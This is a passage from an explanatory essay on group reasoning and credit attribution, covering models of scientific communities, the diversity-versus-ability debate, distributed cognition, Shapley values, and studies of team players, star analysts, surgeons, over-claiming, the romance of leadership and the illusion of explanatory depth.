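The second row assumes that everyone using a successful method shares the credit equally. When all ten scientites use A, which then has a 60% chance of success, each can expect a tenth of that, or 0.06 of the credit. The first to switch to B has only a 15% chance of success but would get all the credit, and so can expect 0.15. Scientists keep switching until three are on B, when nobody gains by moving. The desire for credit brings the group close to the best division of labour, although nobody intended that.

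Scientists who care only about the truth would divide six to four if they asked where they would add most to the community's chance of success, so the example doesn't show that science needs selfish people. Kitcher's argument counts against truth-seekers who ask only which method is better. Competition for credit can also cause problems that the example leaves out, such as secrecy.

### Can scientists share too much?

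If a community benefits from pursuing several approaches, it might also benefit from communicating less, since people who share all their results tend to reach the same view. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) illustrates this with four medical researchers, who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% respectively. The two whose estimates are above 50% test the new treatment, and the others continue with the old one, which provides no evidence about the new one.

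Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests have slightly discouraging results. Each such result has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so together they multiply the odds that it is better by (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9. If everyone sees both results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence in the new treatment falls from 66% to 46%. All four researchers now prefer the old treatment, so the community permanently abandons the better one. When the new treatment is better, both results are discouraging 16% of the time. If the optimist had seen only their own result, their confidence would have fallen to 56%, and they would have tested the treatment again.

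Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers. Each simulation ran until everyone had abandoned the new treatment or become almost certain it was better. Groups arranged in a circle, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, found the better treatment more often than groups where everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. Zollman also checked every possible network of six people and found the same trade-off. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group.

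This advantage, known as the Zollman effect, depends heavily on how hard the problem is. In Zollman's simulations, the better treatment succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of parameter values. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5% or more.

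Larger communities also gained little accuracy from the circle. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the circle found the better treatment in 100% of runs, compared with 99.1% for the fully connected group, but took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20. The circle's advantage in accuracy was largest when researchers were few, their samples were small and the treatments were nearly equal, because a run of bad luck could then mislead everyone in the fully connected group.

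Rosenstock and colleagues never found the effect reversed in this model, so Zollman's result holds, but more narrowly than it first appeared. They point out that the community could also protect a promising treatment by requiring more data before dropping it, or by having some people keep testing it. Either would let scientists keep using all the available evidence. In a related model where researchers regularly try the option they think is worse, fully connected groups do better than circles.

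Experiments give the general idea some support. Zollman's later review describes several studies in which people searched for good solutions while seeing only some of the others' attempts. Limiting information sometimes helped the group by keeping attempts more varied.

### Do diverse groups beat able ones?

Variety may also matter when choosing a group's members. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, present a theorem and a simulation in which groups of randomly chosen problem solvers beat groups of the best individual ones. Hong and Page summarise this as "diversity trumps ability", where diversity means different ways of tackling a problem, not differences in identity such as race or gender.

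In the theorem, there is a finite set of possible solutions, one of which is the best. Solvers start at a random solution and look for better ones until they get stuck. The theorem has four main premises:

- Solvers never end up with a worse solution than they started with, and searching again from where they stopped gets them no further.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
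- For every solution except the best, at least one solver would not get stuck there.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Hong and Page also assume that a group gets stuck only where all its members would. This holds, for example, if each member takes over where the previous one stopped. They then draw solvers at random from a population, and the same type can be drawn any number of times. According to the theorem, for some group sizes, a random group outperforms an equally large group of the best solvers from a bigger random pool.

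In the proof, a large enough random group contains every type of solver, so somebody can always make progress and the group finds the best solution. A group of the best individual solvers, if drawn from a large enough pool, consists entirely of copies of the single best type. These copies all get stuck in the same places, so together they do no better than one of them alone, which sometimes fails to find the best solution.

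#### Thompson's objections

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that this result is trivial and has no bearing on hiring. Suppose there are six equally common types of solver. A random group of fifty has a better than 99.9% chance of including all six types. A pool of ten thousand will include well over fifty solvers of the best type, so the best fifty will be identical. The theorem therefore compares a group containing every type with fifty identical solvers, a choice employers do not face because real applicants differ.

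Thompson also found an error in the theorem. If two solutions are equally good, one solver may move from the first to the second and another may move back. Neither is stuck, so the third premise holds, but they never make progress. The theorem becomes correct if no two solutions have the same value and solvers take turns.

The simulation doesn't rely on clones, so it is better evidence than the theorem. It places 2,000 solutions with random values between 0 and 100 around a circle. Each solver has three different step lengths, for example 1, 4 and 11, and moves forward by one of them whenever that reaches a higher value. With steps of up to 20, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 93.5, while groups of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 96.1.

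Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness. Groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median of 200 random groups, which shouldn't happen if diversity were the cause.

This test depends on how one measures diversity. Hong and Page compare two solvers' step lengths position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different. But these solvers get stuck in the same places, since both can reach the same three points. The number of different step lengths in the whole group is a better measure for this task.

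Thompson lists the members of two groups from one run. The ten best solvers had 10 different step lengths between them, while the ten random solvers had 19 of the possible 20. The first group gets stuck at any point that is higher than the 10 points it can reach, and such points have an average value of 100 × 11/12, or 91.7. For the second group, the average is 100 × 20/21, or 95.2. The gap is similar to the one Hong and Page reported, so diversity in the sense of how many different step lengths a group has does explain the result, even though their measure of diversity doesn't capture this well.

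#### How far the result extends

The simulation is less informative about ability because its solvers differed little in skill. In one run with steps of up to 12, the best solver averaged 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing members at random lost very little skill. The values around the circle were also completely irregular. Zollman concludes in a review that diversity matters little on easier problems, where nearby solutions have similar values and individuals can find the best one themselves.

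Reijula and Kuorikoski's 2022 replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that Hong and Page's models do not provide reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also criticises the use of the theorem to defend democracy, but accepts that diversity can be important.

Despite these criticisms, Hong and Page's work supports the more modest claim that picking the best individuals isn't a sound rule for every kind of team. Mayo-Wilson, who makes this point, contrasts such teams with a relay team, for which a track coach should pick the fastest runners. A relay team's time is the sum of its runners' times, but in a search, a second person who gets stuck in the same places as the first adds nothing, however good they are.

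### Can a ship's crew know something that no sailor knows?

So far, a group's reasoning has meant the quality of its results. Some researchers go further and describe the group itself as thinking. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins makes this case with a study of navigation on a US Navy ship.

Near land, the crew worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the bridge measured the directions of landmarks and reported them by telephone. Another sailor wrote the numbers down, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart. Someone who sees a lighthouse due north knows only that the ship is on a line running south from it. If someone else sees a tower due east, the ship is also on a line running west from the tower, so it must be where the two lines cross.

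Hutchins defines computation as passing information from one representation to another, here from a dial to a spoken number, a written entry and a line on a chart. By this definition, the crew and its instruments computed the position together, and no individual performed the whole computation. Researchers call this distributed cognition.

The crew also developed a new procedure that no one had designed. A power failure disabled the gyrocompass as the ship entered a harbour, so the sailors could no longer read true directions from a dial. For each landmark, they now had to add four numbers: the magnetic compass heading, two corrections, and the landmark's direction relative to the bow. After a chaotic start, they settled on a stable way of sharing the arithmetic. Hutchins concluded that important parts of this arrangement came from people adjusting to one another's work rather than from a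 plan.

The plotter knew the ship's position as soon as the lines crossed, so we need not conclude that the crew *knew* it in a sense that goes beyond what its members knew. The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that saying a group believes something just means that all or most of its members do. Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, accepted in 2007 that cognition can be distributed across people and instruments, but held that only the people know anything. A compass has no beliefs and can't take responsibility for a mistake, and connecting it to a crew doesn't create another knower.

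A court that votes only on premises is a problem for Quinton's view, because it can reach a conclusion that every judge rejects. In *On Social Facts* (1989), Margaret Gilbert argues instead that people can jointly commit themselves to a view as a body, even if they don't hold it personally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* credits the book with a forceful case for "plural subjects". Someone who thinks that only individuals know things can reply that the court has issued a ruling by an agreed procedure, but nobody believes the ruling is correct.

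Large research projects are a harder case for individualists. In 1985, the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work behind it. Either each author knew the result without having most of the evidence, or the team knew it and its members didn't. Individualists can accept the first option, since people know many things on trust, such as their own date of birth.

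Much of the disagreement is about what "knowing" requires. The ship's crew as a group qualifies if an accurate record that reliably guides action is enough, but only the individual sailors do if knowing requires a mind that understands the record. On either view, the chart's accuracy is poor evidence of any one sailor's skill at navigation, because a sailor could report the directions of landmarks flawlessly for years without being able to work out the ship's position.

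## How much of a group's result is due to each member?

Employers, prize committees and hospital regulators often want to know how much of a joint result to credit to each person. When members' efforts depend on one another, there may be no single right way to divide the result. There is a definite answer to how the result would change if someone else took a member's place, but finding it usually requires observing the same person in several groups.

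### When contributions don't add up

If two people pick apples in separate rows and fill 12 and 8 baskets, each person's contribution is clear, because each would have filled the same number without the other.

Now suppose that A builds tables and B is a salesperson. Working alone, A sells 10 tables a month, and B, who can't build tables, sells none. Together they sell 30. There are at least three ways to count what each contributes:

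| Way of counting | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each produces alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| What the pair loses if that person leaves | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The second row gives each person's marginal contribution, which is the change in a group's result when one member joins or leaves. The solo results leave out the 20 extra tables that A and B sell only as a pair, while the marginal contributions count them twice, because the group loses all 20 if either person leaves. All three rows use the same correct sales figures, so better data wouldn't remove the disagreement.

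The right figure depends on the decision. If B threatens to leave, the relevant figure is 20, because A would lose 20 tables a month. But the business can't pay both people their full marginal contribution, because that would take the proceeds of 50 tables a month and they sell only 30.

Marginal contributions can also be too small. Suppose C, who sells exactly as well as B, joins the group, and the three still sell 30 tables because A can't build any more. Sales would stay the same if only one of the two salespeople left, but would fall by 20 tables if both did. A manager who assessed B and C separately might wrongly dismiss both.

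### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's output into shares that always add up to the total. The rule treats members as joining one at a time and credits each with the increase in output when they join. A member's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order. In a group of two, if A joins first, A adds 10 and B adds 20. If B joins first, B adds 0 and A adds 30. The averages are 20 for A and 10 for B.

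In general, write v(S) for what a set S of members produces and n for the size of the whole group. The Shapley value of member i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over every set S that doesn't include i, where s is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i, and the second is what i then adds.

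Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** The shares add up to the whole group's result.
- **Symmetry:** Two members get equal shares if they would add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- **Null player:** A member who adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** If a group carries out two separate projects, a member's share of the combined result is the sum of their shares in each.

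The table-selling example shows why only one division of credit meets these conditions. The business can be split into two imaginary projects. In one, A sells 10 tables with or without B. In the other, A and B sell 20 together and neither sells any alone. B adds nothing to the first project, so A gets credit for all 10 tables. The two are interchangeable in the second, so each gets credit for 10. Across both projects, A is credited with 20 tables and B with 10.

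The equal split of the joint 20 therefore comes from the symmetry condition. The shares would be the same if A worked 200 hours a month and B worked 10, because the formula uses only results. Someone who thinks hours or years of training should count can reject symmetry and use a weighted version of the Shapley value, which doesn't require it.

A person's Shapley value also depends on who else is in the group. Once C has joined, there are six possible orders, and B adds 20 tables in only one of them (A, then B, then C). B's value falls from 10 to 20/6, or 3.3. C's value is also 3.3, and A's rises to 23.3. B is still as good at selling as before, so the value describes B's role in a particular team rather than a fixed trait.

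Calculating it also requires knowing what every subset of the group would produce. A group of three has seven subsets with at least one member, and a group of ten has 1,023. Most organisations have seen no more than a handful of these work together, so they have to estimate the rest, and any errors in the estimates make the shares less reliable.

### Assigning people to several teams at random

If a team does better than expected once, the result can't show which member was responsible or whether the team was just lucky. But if one person's teams keep doing better than expected while the other members change, that person is probably part of the reason.

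*Team Players* (Weidmann and Deming, 2021) reports an experiment based on this idea. Participants first worked alone on three tasks: memorising words, images and stories; completing patterns of shapes; and finding the maximum of an unknown function by trial and error. They then came to a laboratory twice, each time working in two different teams of three on new versions of the tasks. The researchers assigned people to teams at random, except that each team had one member from each third of the range of individual skill: top, middle and bottom. The final sample had 255 people in 343 teams.

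Weidmann and Deming predicted each team's score from its members' individual scores on the same task. They then averaged how far each person's teams scored above or below the prediction, and called people with high averages "team players". A chess grandmaster will improve a chess team's results, but counts as a team player only if the team improves by more than the grandmaster's own skill predicts.

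Replacing a member with someone one standard deviation higher on the measure of being a team player raised a team's score by about 0.13 standard deviations (p = 0.026). An equivalent difference in skill at the task raised it by about 0.2, so being a team player mattered about 65% as much. Both effects are modest. If the effects of three members add up, differences on the team-player measure account for about 5% (3 × 0.13²) of the variation in team scores on a task.

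Adjusting for task skill, which a test taken alone can measure, reduced the standard deviation of people's effect on their teams by about half, from 0.244 to 0.129. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, fell by 72%. Task skill therefore explains most of the variance in what people contribute, not about half of it, the share Weidmann and Deming give.

#### Who is a good team player?

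Of the traits that the researchers tested, only social perceptiveness was related to being a team player, with a correlation of 0.16. They measured it with Reading the Mind in the Eyes, the same test that predicted the c factor in 2010. IQ had a correlation of only 0.05 with being a team player, which was not significant, and age, gender, education and three personality traits didn't predict being a team player either. IQ did correlate with a person's total effect on a team, at 0.37, but almost entirely because people with a higher IQ were better at the tasks.

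Team players may improve results by getting others to try harder. Teams with at least one strong team player submitted their answers to the shapes task early 5% of the time, compared with 13% for other teams. In the memory task, most teams gave each member different material to memorise. People remembered their own material slightly better when their teammates had scored higher on the eyes test, even though those teammates hadn't seen that material and so couldn't supply the answers.

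#### Is the effect real?

Imprecise skill tests could produce the same pattern. If someone had a bad day when tested alone, their teams would keep beating predictions that were too low, and they would look like a team player. When Weidmann and Deming used all three skill scores to predict each result, the effect fell from 0.129 to 0.106 and was significant only at the 10% level. A further correction for imprecise tests raised it to 0.159, which is surprising because imprecise tests should inflate the effect and a correction should reduce it.

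The last session provided a separate check because its task had not been used to identify the team players. In it, 85 teams worked on a letters-to-numbers problem like Laughlin's. Teams scored 0.145 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in their average on the team player measure, but this was not significant (p = 0.185). Teams with at least one strong team player did significantly better (p = 0.041), but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

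The experiment is therefore good evidence that some people improve strangers' results on familiar tasks, but only weak evidence that they would do so on a new task. It can't reliably identify individual team players, because nobody was in more than four teams. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) have since used the same method to study managers, randomly assigning each to several teams.

### Inferring contributions from joint publications

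Many scientists publish with dozens of different people over a career, though co-authors are not assigned at random. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, used these changes in collaborators to estimate individual contributions to 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. They measured a work's impact by how often later works cited it.

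Their model gives each person an index a, roughly the impact one would expect of that person's solo work. It predicts the impact of a team of n people as

b × [(a₁^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ),

where b is the advantage or disadvantage of working in a team of that size, and ρ determines how much weight the stronger and weaker members get. If ρ is 1, the second part is the ordinary average. As ρ increases, it approaches the index of the best member, and as ρ becomes more negative, it approaches that of the weakest. Solo work gives direct evidence about a person's index. Joint work gives indirect evidence, because the co-authors' other publications help show how much of its impact to expect from them.

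Teams had a substantial advantage over people working alone, but it shrank as the difference between members' indices grew. The best value of ρ was typically near −1, the value that gives the harmonic mean. For two people with indices of 10 and 40, the harmonic mean is 2/(1/10 + 1/40) = 16, well below the ordinary average of 25. Doubling the weaker person's index would raise the harmonic mean by 67%, to 26.7, while doubling the stronger person's would raise it by only 11%, to 17.8.

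This could mean that a weaker co-author limits what stronger ones can achieve, but it could also reflect how scientists choose their partners and projects. A professor might save the boldest ideas for well-known colleagues and give students safe projects that few people will cite. A student's low index would then predict a low-impact paper even if the student did excellent work. The model can't rule this out because it describes which combinations of people produce highly cited work, not what would happen if they were reassigned.

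The index predicted the impact of publications that were not used to estimate it, and was more accurate than existing measures of individual impact. Something about a scientist therefore carries over from one set of co-authors to the next. This may include reputation, funding and a good laboratory as well as ability, since these often stay the same when co-authors change.

### Star analysts who change employers

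People who change employers leave most of their colleagues and equipment behind, so comparing their results before and after the move should show how much of their performance they take with them. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed stock analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. These analysts study companies in one industry and advise large investors about those companies' shares. Every year, the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks those investors to rate the analysts who helped them most, and publishes the top four in each industry. The study counted the 1,052 analysts who appeared in these rankings as stars.

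Analysts are well suited to this question because little else changes when they switch employers. Most keep covering the same industry for the same clients, and few have to leave the New York area. Of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street, 85% thought an analyst's performance didn't depend on the employer.

However, the stars' performance fell by about 20% on average after a move and hadn't recovered five years later. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank took three days to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in less than an hour.

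The decline depended on the kind of move, as Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) report in *Can They Take It With Them?*:

| Kind of move | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| To a bank with fewer capabilities | Among the largest declines |
| Alone, without colleagues | Among the largest declines |
| To a bank with similar capabilities | A decline lasting two years |
| To a bank with greater capabilities | No significant decline |
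| With other members of the team | No significant decline |

#### Could the stars have declined anyway?

Some decline is likely even if employers make no difference. A top ranking is partly due to luck, which is unlikely to repeat the next year. Statisticians call the resulting decline regression to the mean. If scores in successive years correlate at 0.7, analysts who are two standard deviations above average one year will on average be only 1.4 above it the next, whether or not they change employers. Analysts who are already ranked first also can't rise any further, so any change in their rank is a decline.

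Comparing movers with stars who stayed removes much of this effect, since those who stayed had been lucky too. Groysberg and colleagues found that, from the third year on, analysts who had moved between similar banks did as well as those who stayed. This recovery is hard to explain by luck alone, because when a lucky streak ends, performance falls to its usual level and stays there. Someone learning to work with new colleagues and systems, however, should improve again.

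Comparing movers with stayers can still mislead if the two groups already differed before the move. Rival banks may make offers just after an analyst's best year, when luck has raised the analyst's results above their usual level. Analysts who expect to decline may accept jobs at weaker banks, while those who can persuade a whole team to follow them may be unusually capable. These differences could account for part of the pattern, though they are less likely to explain the brief decline after moves between similar banks than the lasting decline after moves to weaker ones.

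The rankings also measure more than skill at analysis. According to *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?*, investors typically place accurate earnings forecasts and good stock picks near the bottom of a dozen or so criteria, and rank responsiveness highly. An analyst who moves to a firm with fewer assistants and a weaker sales team may answer clients more slowly and lose votes while making forecasts that are just as good. The lost votes would reflect a real decline in service, but the analyst's judgement might be unchanged.

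Groysberg and colleagues also cite research on 2,086 mutual fund managers that attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution. Such percentages usually describe what accounts for differences between funds, not how much of one fund's returns came from each source. If every institution were equally good, institutions would account for none of the differences, although managers would still depend on their institutions' traders, data and clients.

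### Surgeons who work in several hospitals

Studying people who work for several organisations at once allows a cleaner comparison, because their results at each can be compared over the same period. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons, many of whom operate at more than one hospital. The surgeons are mostly independent contractors, while the nurses, technicians and others on their teams usually work for one hospital.

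The 2003 working paper *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* covers more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations performed by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In a typical quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals. One of these surgeons lost about one patient in 143 operations at one hospital and five in 74 at another. Sicker patients at the second hospital explained only part of the gap. The researchers chose this surgeon as a stark example, so evidence for a general pattern has to come from the full data.

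Patients of surgeons who operate more often tend to have lower death rates. Huckman and Pisano asked whether it matters where surgeons get that practice. They used the number of operations each surgeon did in the previous quarter to estimate a patient's risk of dying, counting operations at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere. They also took into account the patient's condition and the recent death rates among the surgeon's and the hospital's patients.

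Ten more operations at the same hospital were associated with about 10% lower odds of death, while ten more at other hospitals made almost no difference. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 9% lower odds to 10% higher. But the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.03), so practice at the same hospital seems to matter more.

Regression to the mean is much less of a concern here than with the analysts, because the study included nearly every surgeon rather than only those with exceptional results. Poor hospitals are also unlikely to explain the result, which held when the researchers allowed each hospital its own fixed level of risk.

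Cause and effect could still run the other way, if doctors send more patients to the hospital where a surgeon already does well. Using the previous quarter's operations only partly solves this, because a surgeon who has done well at one hospital for years will have been busy there in both quarters. Even then, the same surgeon would be getting better results at one hospital than at another. A more damaging possibility is that the patients surgeons treat at the hospitals they visit less often are sicker in ways the medical records don't capture.

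Surgeons might do better at their main hospital because they know its staff and routines, or because a hospital gives its busiest surgeons the best nurses and anaesthetists. To separate these explanations, Huckman and Pisano controlled for each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations, as a measure of influence. Practice at the same hospital still predicted fewer deaths, but its effect no longer differed significantly from that of practice elsewhere (p = 0.13). Familiarity is therefore a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't establish it.

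A later study of more than 540,000 bypass operations in the United States found a similar gap. According to CTSNet's *Single Versus Multi-Center Surgeons' Risk-Adjusted Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Procedural Outcomes*, surgeons who worked at several hospitals had 1% more deaths than expected at their main hospital and 17% more at the others. The larger sample makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the gap could partly reflect worse care at the secondary hospitals, regardless of who operates.

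It is harder to tell how much of a surgeon's performance carries over from one hospital to another. In Pennsylvania, the death rate among a surgeon's patients across all hospitals in one quarter weakly predicted deaths in the next, but it no longer did so once the analysis allowed each hospital its own level of risk. A quarter is too short to judge a surgeon, so this result doesn't show that all surgeons are equally good. By chance alone, a surgeon who does 33 operations a quarter, each with a 3% risk of death, will have no deaths in 37% of quarters and two or more in 26%.

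## Why do people take shared ability for their own, or for one leader's?

Researchers needed records of thousands of operations to separate a surgeon's contribution from the hospital's. Most people judge contributions from memory, and they remember more of their own work than of anyone else's. They also tend to credit leaders with what whole organisations do, and to feel that they understand things they would need other people or a search engine to explain.

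### Claims that add up to more than 100%

John Lennon estimated that he had written about 70% of the lyrics of the Beatles song "Eleanor Rigby", while Paul McCartney put his own share at 80%. Schroeder (2017), in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*, uses their dispute to introduce "over-claiming", the tendency to take more credit than one deserves. The two claims add up to 150%, so at least one was too high, but we can't tell which from the total.

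In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, Ross and Sicoly (1979) asked 37 married couples how much each spouse contributed to 20 household activities. According to Schroeder, the spouses' estimates of their own shares added up to 103% on average. Spouses also overestimated their part in starting arguments and messing up the house, so a wish to look good can't be the whole explanation. Ross and Sicoly argued that people find it easier to notice and remember what they did themselves.

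If people overlook what others do, over-claiming should increase with the number of others. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, in *Many hands make overlooked work* (2016), tested this in four studies. Three of them allow a direct comparison between smaller and larger groups:

| Who made the claims | Total claimed in smaller groups | Total claimed in larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of journal articles, rating only themselves | 205% (three authors) | 261% (six authors) |
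| Museum visitors squeezing handgrips | 104% (three people) | 114% (six people) |
| Online panellists recalling groups they had been in | 141% | 171% |

The figures for journal articles are the hardest to interpret because they seem to be scaled up from the claims of first authors, who have usually done the most work. If so, the totals would exceed 100% even if every claim were accurate. An earlier analysis of the same authors gave an average total of 140%.

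The handgrip study gives better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned 339 visitors to groups of three or six, and a counter recorded how often each person squeezed in a minute. In groups of six whose members rated only themselves, the shares they claimed added up to 122.8%, or about 20.5% per person, compared with a true average of 16.7%. A large total can therefore come from an average error of less than four percentage points per member.

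Over-claiming fell when people estimated everyone else's share first, but they may just have been making the numbers add up to 100. The remaining study, of 699 MBA students according to Medical Xpress (2016), addressed this by having some students give only the size of their study group and a list of its members before rating themselves. These students also over-claimed less, although they had not assigned anyone else a number.

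Careless guessing could still explain part of the effect. In a group of six, someone whose true share is 17% can guess up to 83 points too high but only 17 points too low. Random errors would push the sum of the members' estimates above 100%, and more so in larger groups. Listing the other members might reduce this excess just by making people think harder. Asking people to estimate the share of one randomly chosen teammate could separate the explanations, because only careless guessing, not a focus on oneself, would inflate that estimate.

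Over-claiming gets worse when some members contribute indirectly. In another experiment that Schroeder describes, members' claimed shares added up to 110% in groups of three who did the work themselves, and to 120% in groups of two workers and a manager.

### Credit and blame for leaders

In 1985 James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich coined the term "romance of leadership" for people's tendency to credit or blame leaders for an organisation's success or failure. They suggested that people find such explanations reassuring. As Collinson and colleagues (2018) put it in *'No More Heroes'*, a leader offers a simple cause for events that are complex and hard to predict.

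Meindl and his co-authors studied interest in leadership in the press, in academic journals and among students, then ran three experiments in which people read about an organisation's results and judged what had caused them. In *The Romance Lives On*, Bligh and Schyns report that readers attributed the results to the leader more than to subordinates or outside causes, though these were equally likely, especially when the results were extremely good or bad.

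The experiments show that readers favored explanations based on leaders, but not that they were wrong to do so. The readers had little information about the true cause. If leaders generally have more influence than other employees, it would be reasonable to suspect the leader first. Meindl did not deny that leaders matter, but wrote that "it is easier to believe in leadership than to prove it".

Donald Gibson and Scott Schroeder found in 2003 that people blamed senior managers more than junior staff for failures, but did not give them more credit for successes. People also gave a group less credit and less blame than an individual, even though the descriptions differed only in the label.

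A follow-up by Meindl and Ehrlich in 1987 has not held up well. They gave 111 MBA students a fact sheet about a firm's sales, profits and share price. Every version had the same figures but gave a different reason for the firm's success: its leaders, its employees, the market or government regulation. Students who read that leadership was the reason rated the firm as more profitable and less risky.

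Hammond, Schyns and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Romance of Leadership*, with 292 MBA students and then 448 working adults. Neither sample gave reliable evidence that crediting the leader improved people's view of the firm. When they combined the samples, the only significant difference was in how positively people rated the firm's performance on a general scale. The average rating was 7.38 when success was credited to leadership, 7.31 when it was credited to employees and 6.88 when it was credited to regulation. So people may have been slightly less impressed by success credited to regulation, but they valued success credited to employees almost as much as success credited to leaders.

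The replications tested whether a result looks better to people when someone has already attributed it to a leader. They don't directly undermine the 1985 finding, which came from experiments on whether people make that attribution themselves.

### Evidence that leaders sometimes matter

Whether people give leaders too much credit depends on how much leaders contribute. Comparing firms with different chief executives (CEOs) can't establish this, because successful firms may attract better CEOs, and boards often replace a CEO when the firm is already in trouble. Studying firms whose CEO unexpectedly dies or falls ill largely avoids these problems.

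Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied 449 deaths of CEOs at US public companies between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them sudden. In the four days around the announcement of a sudden death, the firm's shares fell by an average of about 1% relative to their expected return, which was not statistically significant. The average was small because gains and losses cancelled out. In a tenth of cases the shares fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. On average, shares fell by 5.9% when a young founder died and rose by 7.0% when an old one did.

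Share prices reflect only what investors believe, and investors may romanticise leaders too, so Jenter and colleagues also checked which firms later failed. Over three years, the third of firms with the worst share price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar firms, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Investors seem to have had some idea which CEOs were helping. Some of the difference could instead reflect how well each firm could withstand any disruption, but the speed and type of succession explained little of the share price reactions.

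A 13% fall in the firm's value reflects the difference between the CEO and the expected successor, who inherits the same employees, products and customers. It is closer to the effect of replacing one member of a group than to that member's share of the credit, so it doesn't mean that the CEO had produced 13% of the firm's value.

Illness allows a different comparison, because the CEO usually comes back. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) compares Danish firms' results in years when the CEO was in hospital with their results in other years under the same CEO. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen worked, reports that across nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized firms, profitability was 7% lower in years when the CEO spent five to seven days in hospital. It also reports that a CEO's absence cost more than twice as much as another senior manager's.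 A week is 2% of a year, so the estimate probably includes the effects of illness before the stay and recovery after it.

Leaders can thus greatly help or harm their firms without being responsible for most of what those firms achieve. Because the size of this effect varies so much, a firm's success is not good evidence of its CEO's ability. Investors welcomed many of the deaths in the US study, which suggests that some firms had been doing well despite their leaders.

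### Understanding that belongs to other people

Over-claiming and the romance of leadership are about who gets credit for results. People also overestimate how much they know, perhaps partly because they rely so much on other people's knowledge.

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure, in which participants first learned from examples what counted as shallow, partial or deep understanding. After rating the items, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

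The psychologist Steven Sloman told Cook, in *You Do Not Think Alone*, that people first rated their understanding of a mechanism around the middle of the scale. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as the names of capitals, so it isn't just general overconfidence.

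The first experiment had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but later studies have found the same drop in other adults and in children. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) also found it when people explained political policies, in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. They did not reproduce a further claim that explaining a policy makes people's views on it less extreme.

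One objection is that people may misunderstand what they are rating. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker "works" usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works. People who rate their understanding of zippers as a 4 may be correctly reporting that they can use them. The training examples should have reduced this confusion but may not have removed it.

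The drop in ratings also doesn't show where the original confidence came from. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) tested whether it could come from other people's knowledge. Participants read about invented natural phenomena, such as a glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain. Some read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others that scientists did not yet understand it. The first group rated their own understanding higher, although neither group had been given an explanation.

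The effect was small, and most people correctly said that they understood very little. The first of the four experiments had 69 participants, according to Brown University (2016), where Sloman works. But the effect recurred, and Fullerton, Sloman and Chan also found it in China (*Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*).

In the second experiment, the effect disappeared when scientists understood the phenomenon but kept their explanation secret. Secrecy should have made no difference if people were reasoning that anything scientists understand can't be too mysterious. The result fits better with the idea that people count knowledge as partly their own when they could get hold of it.

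### Search engines

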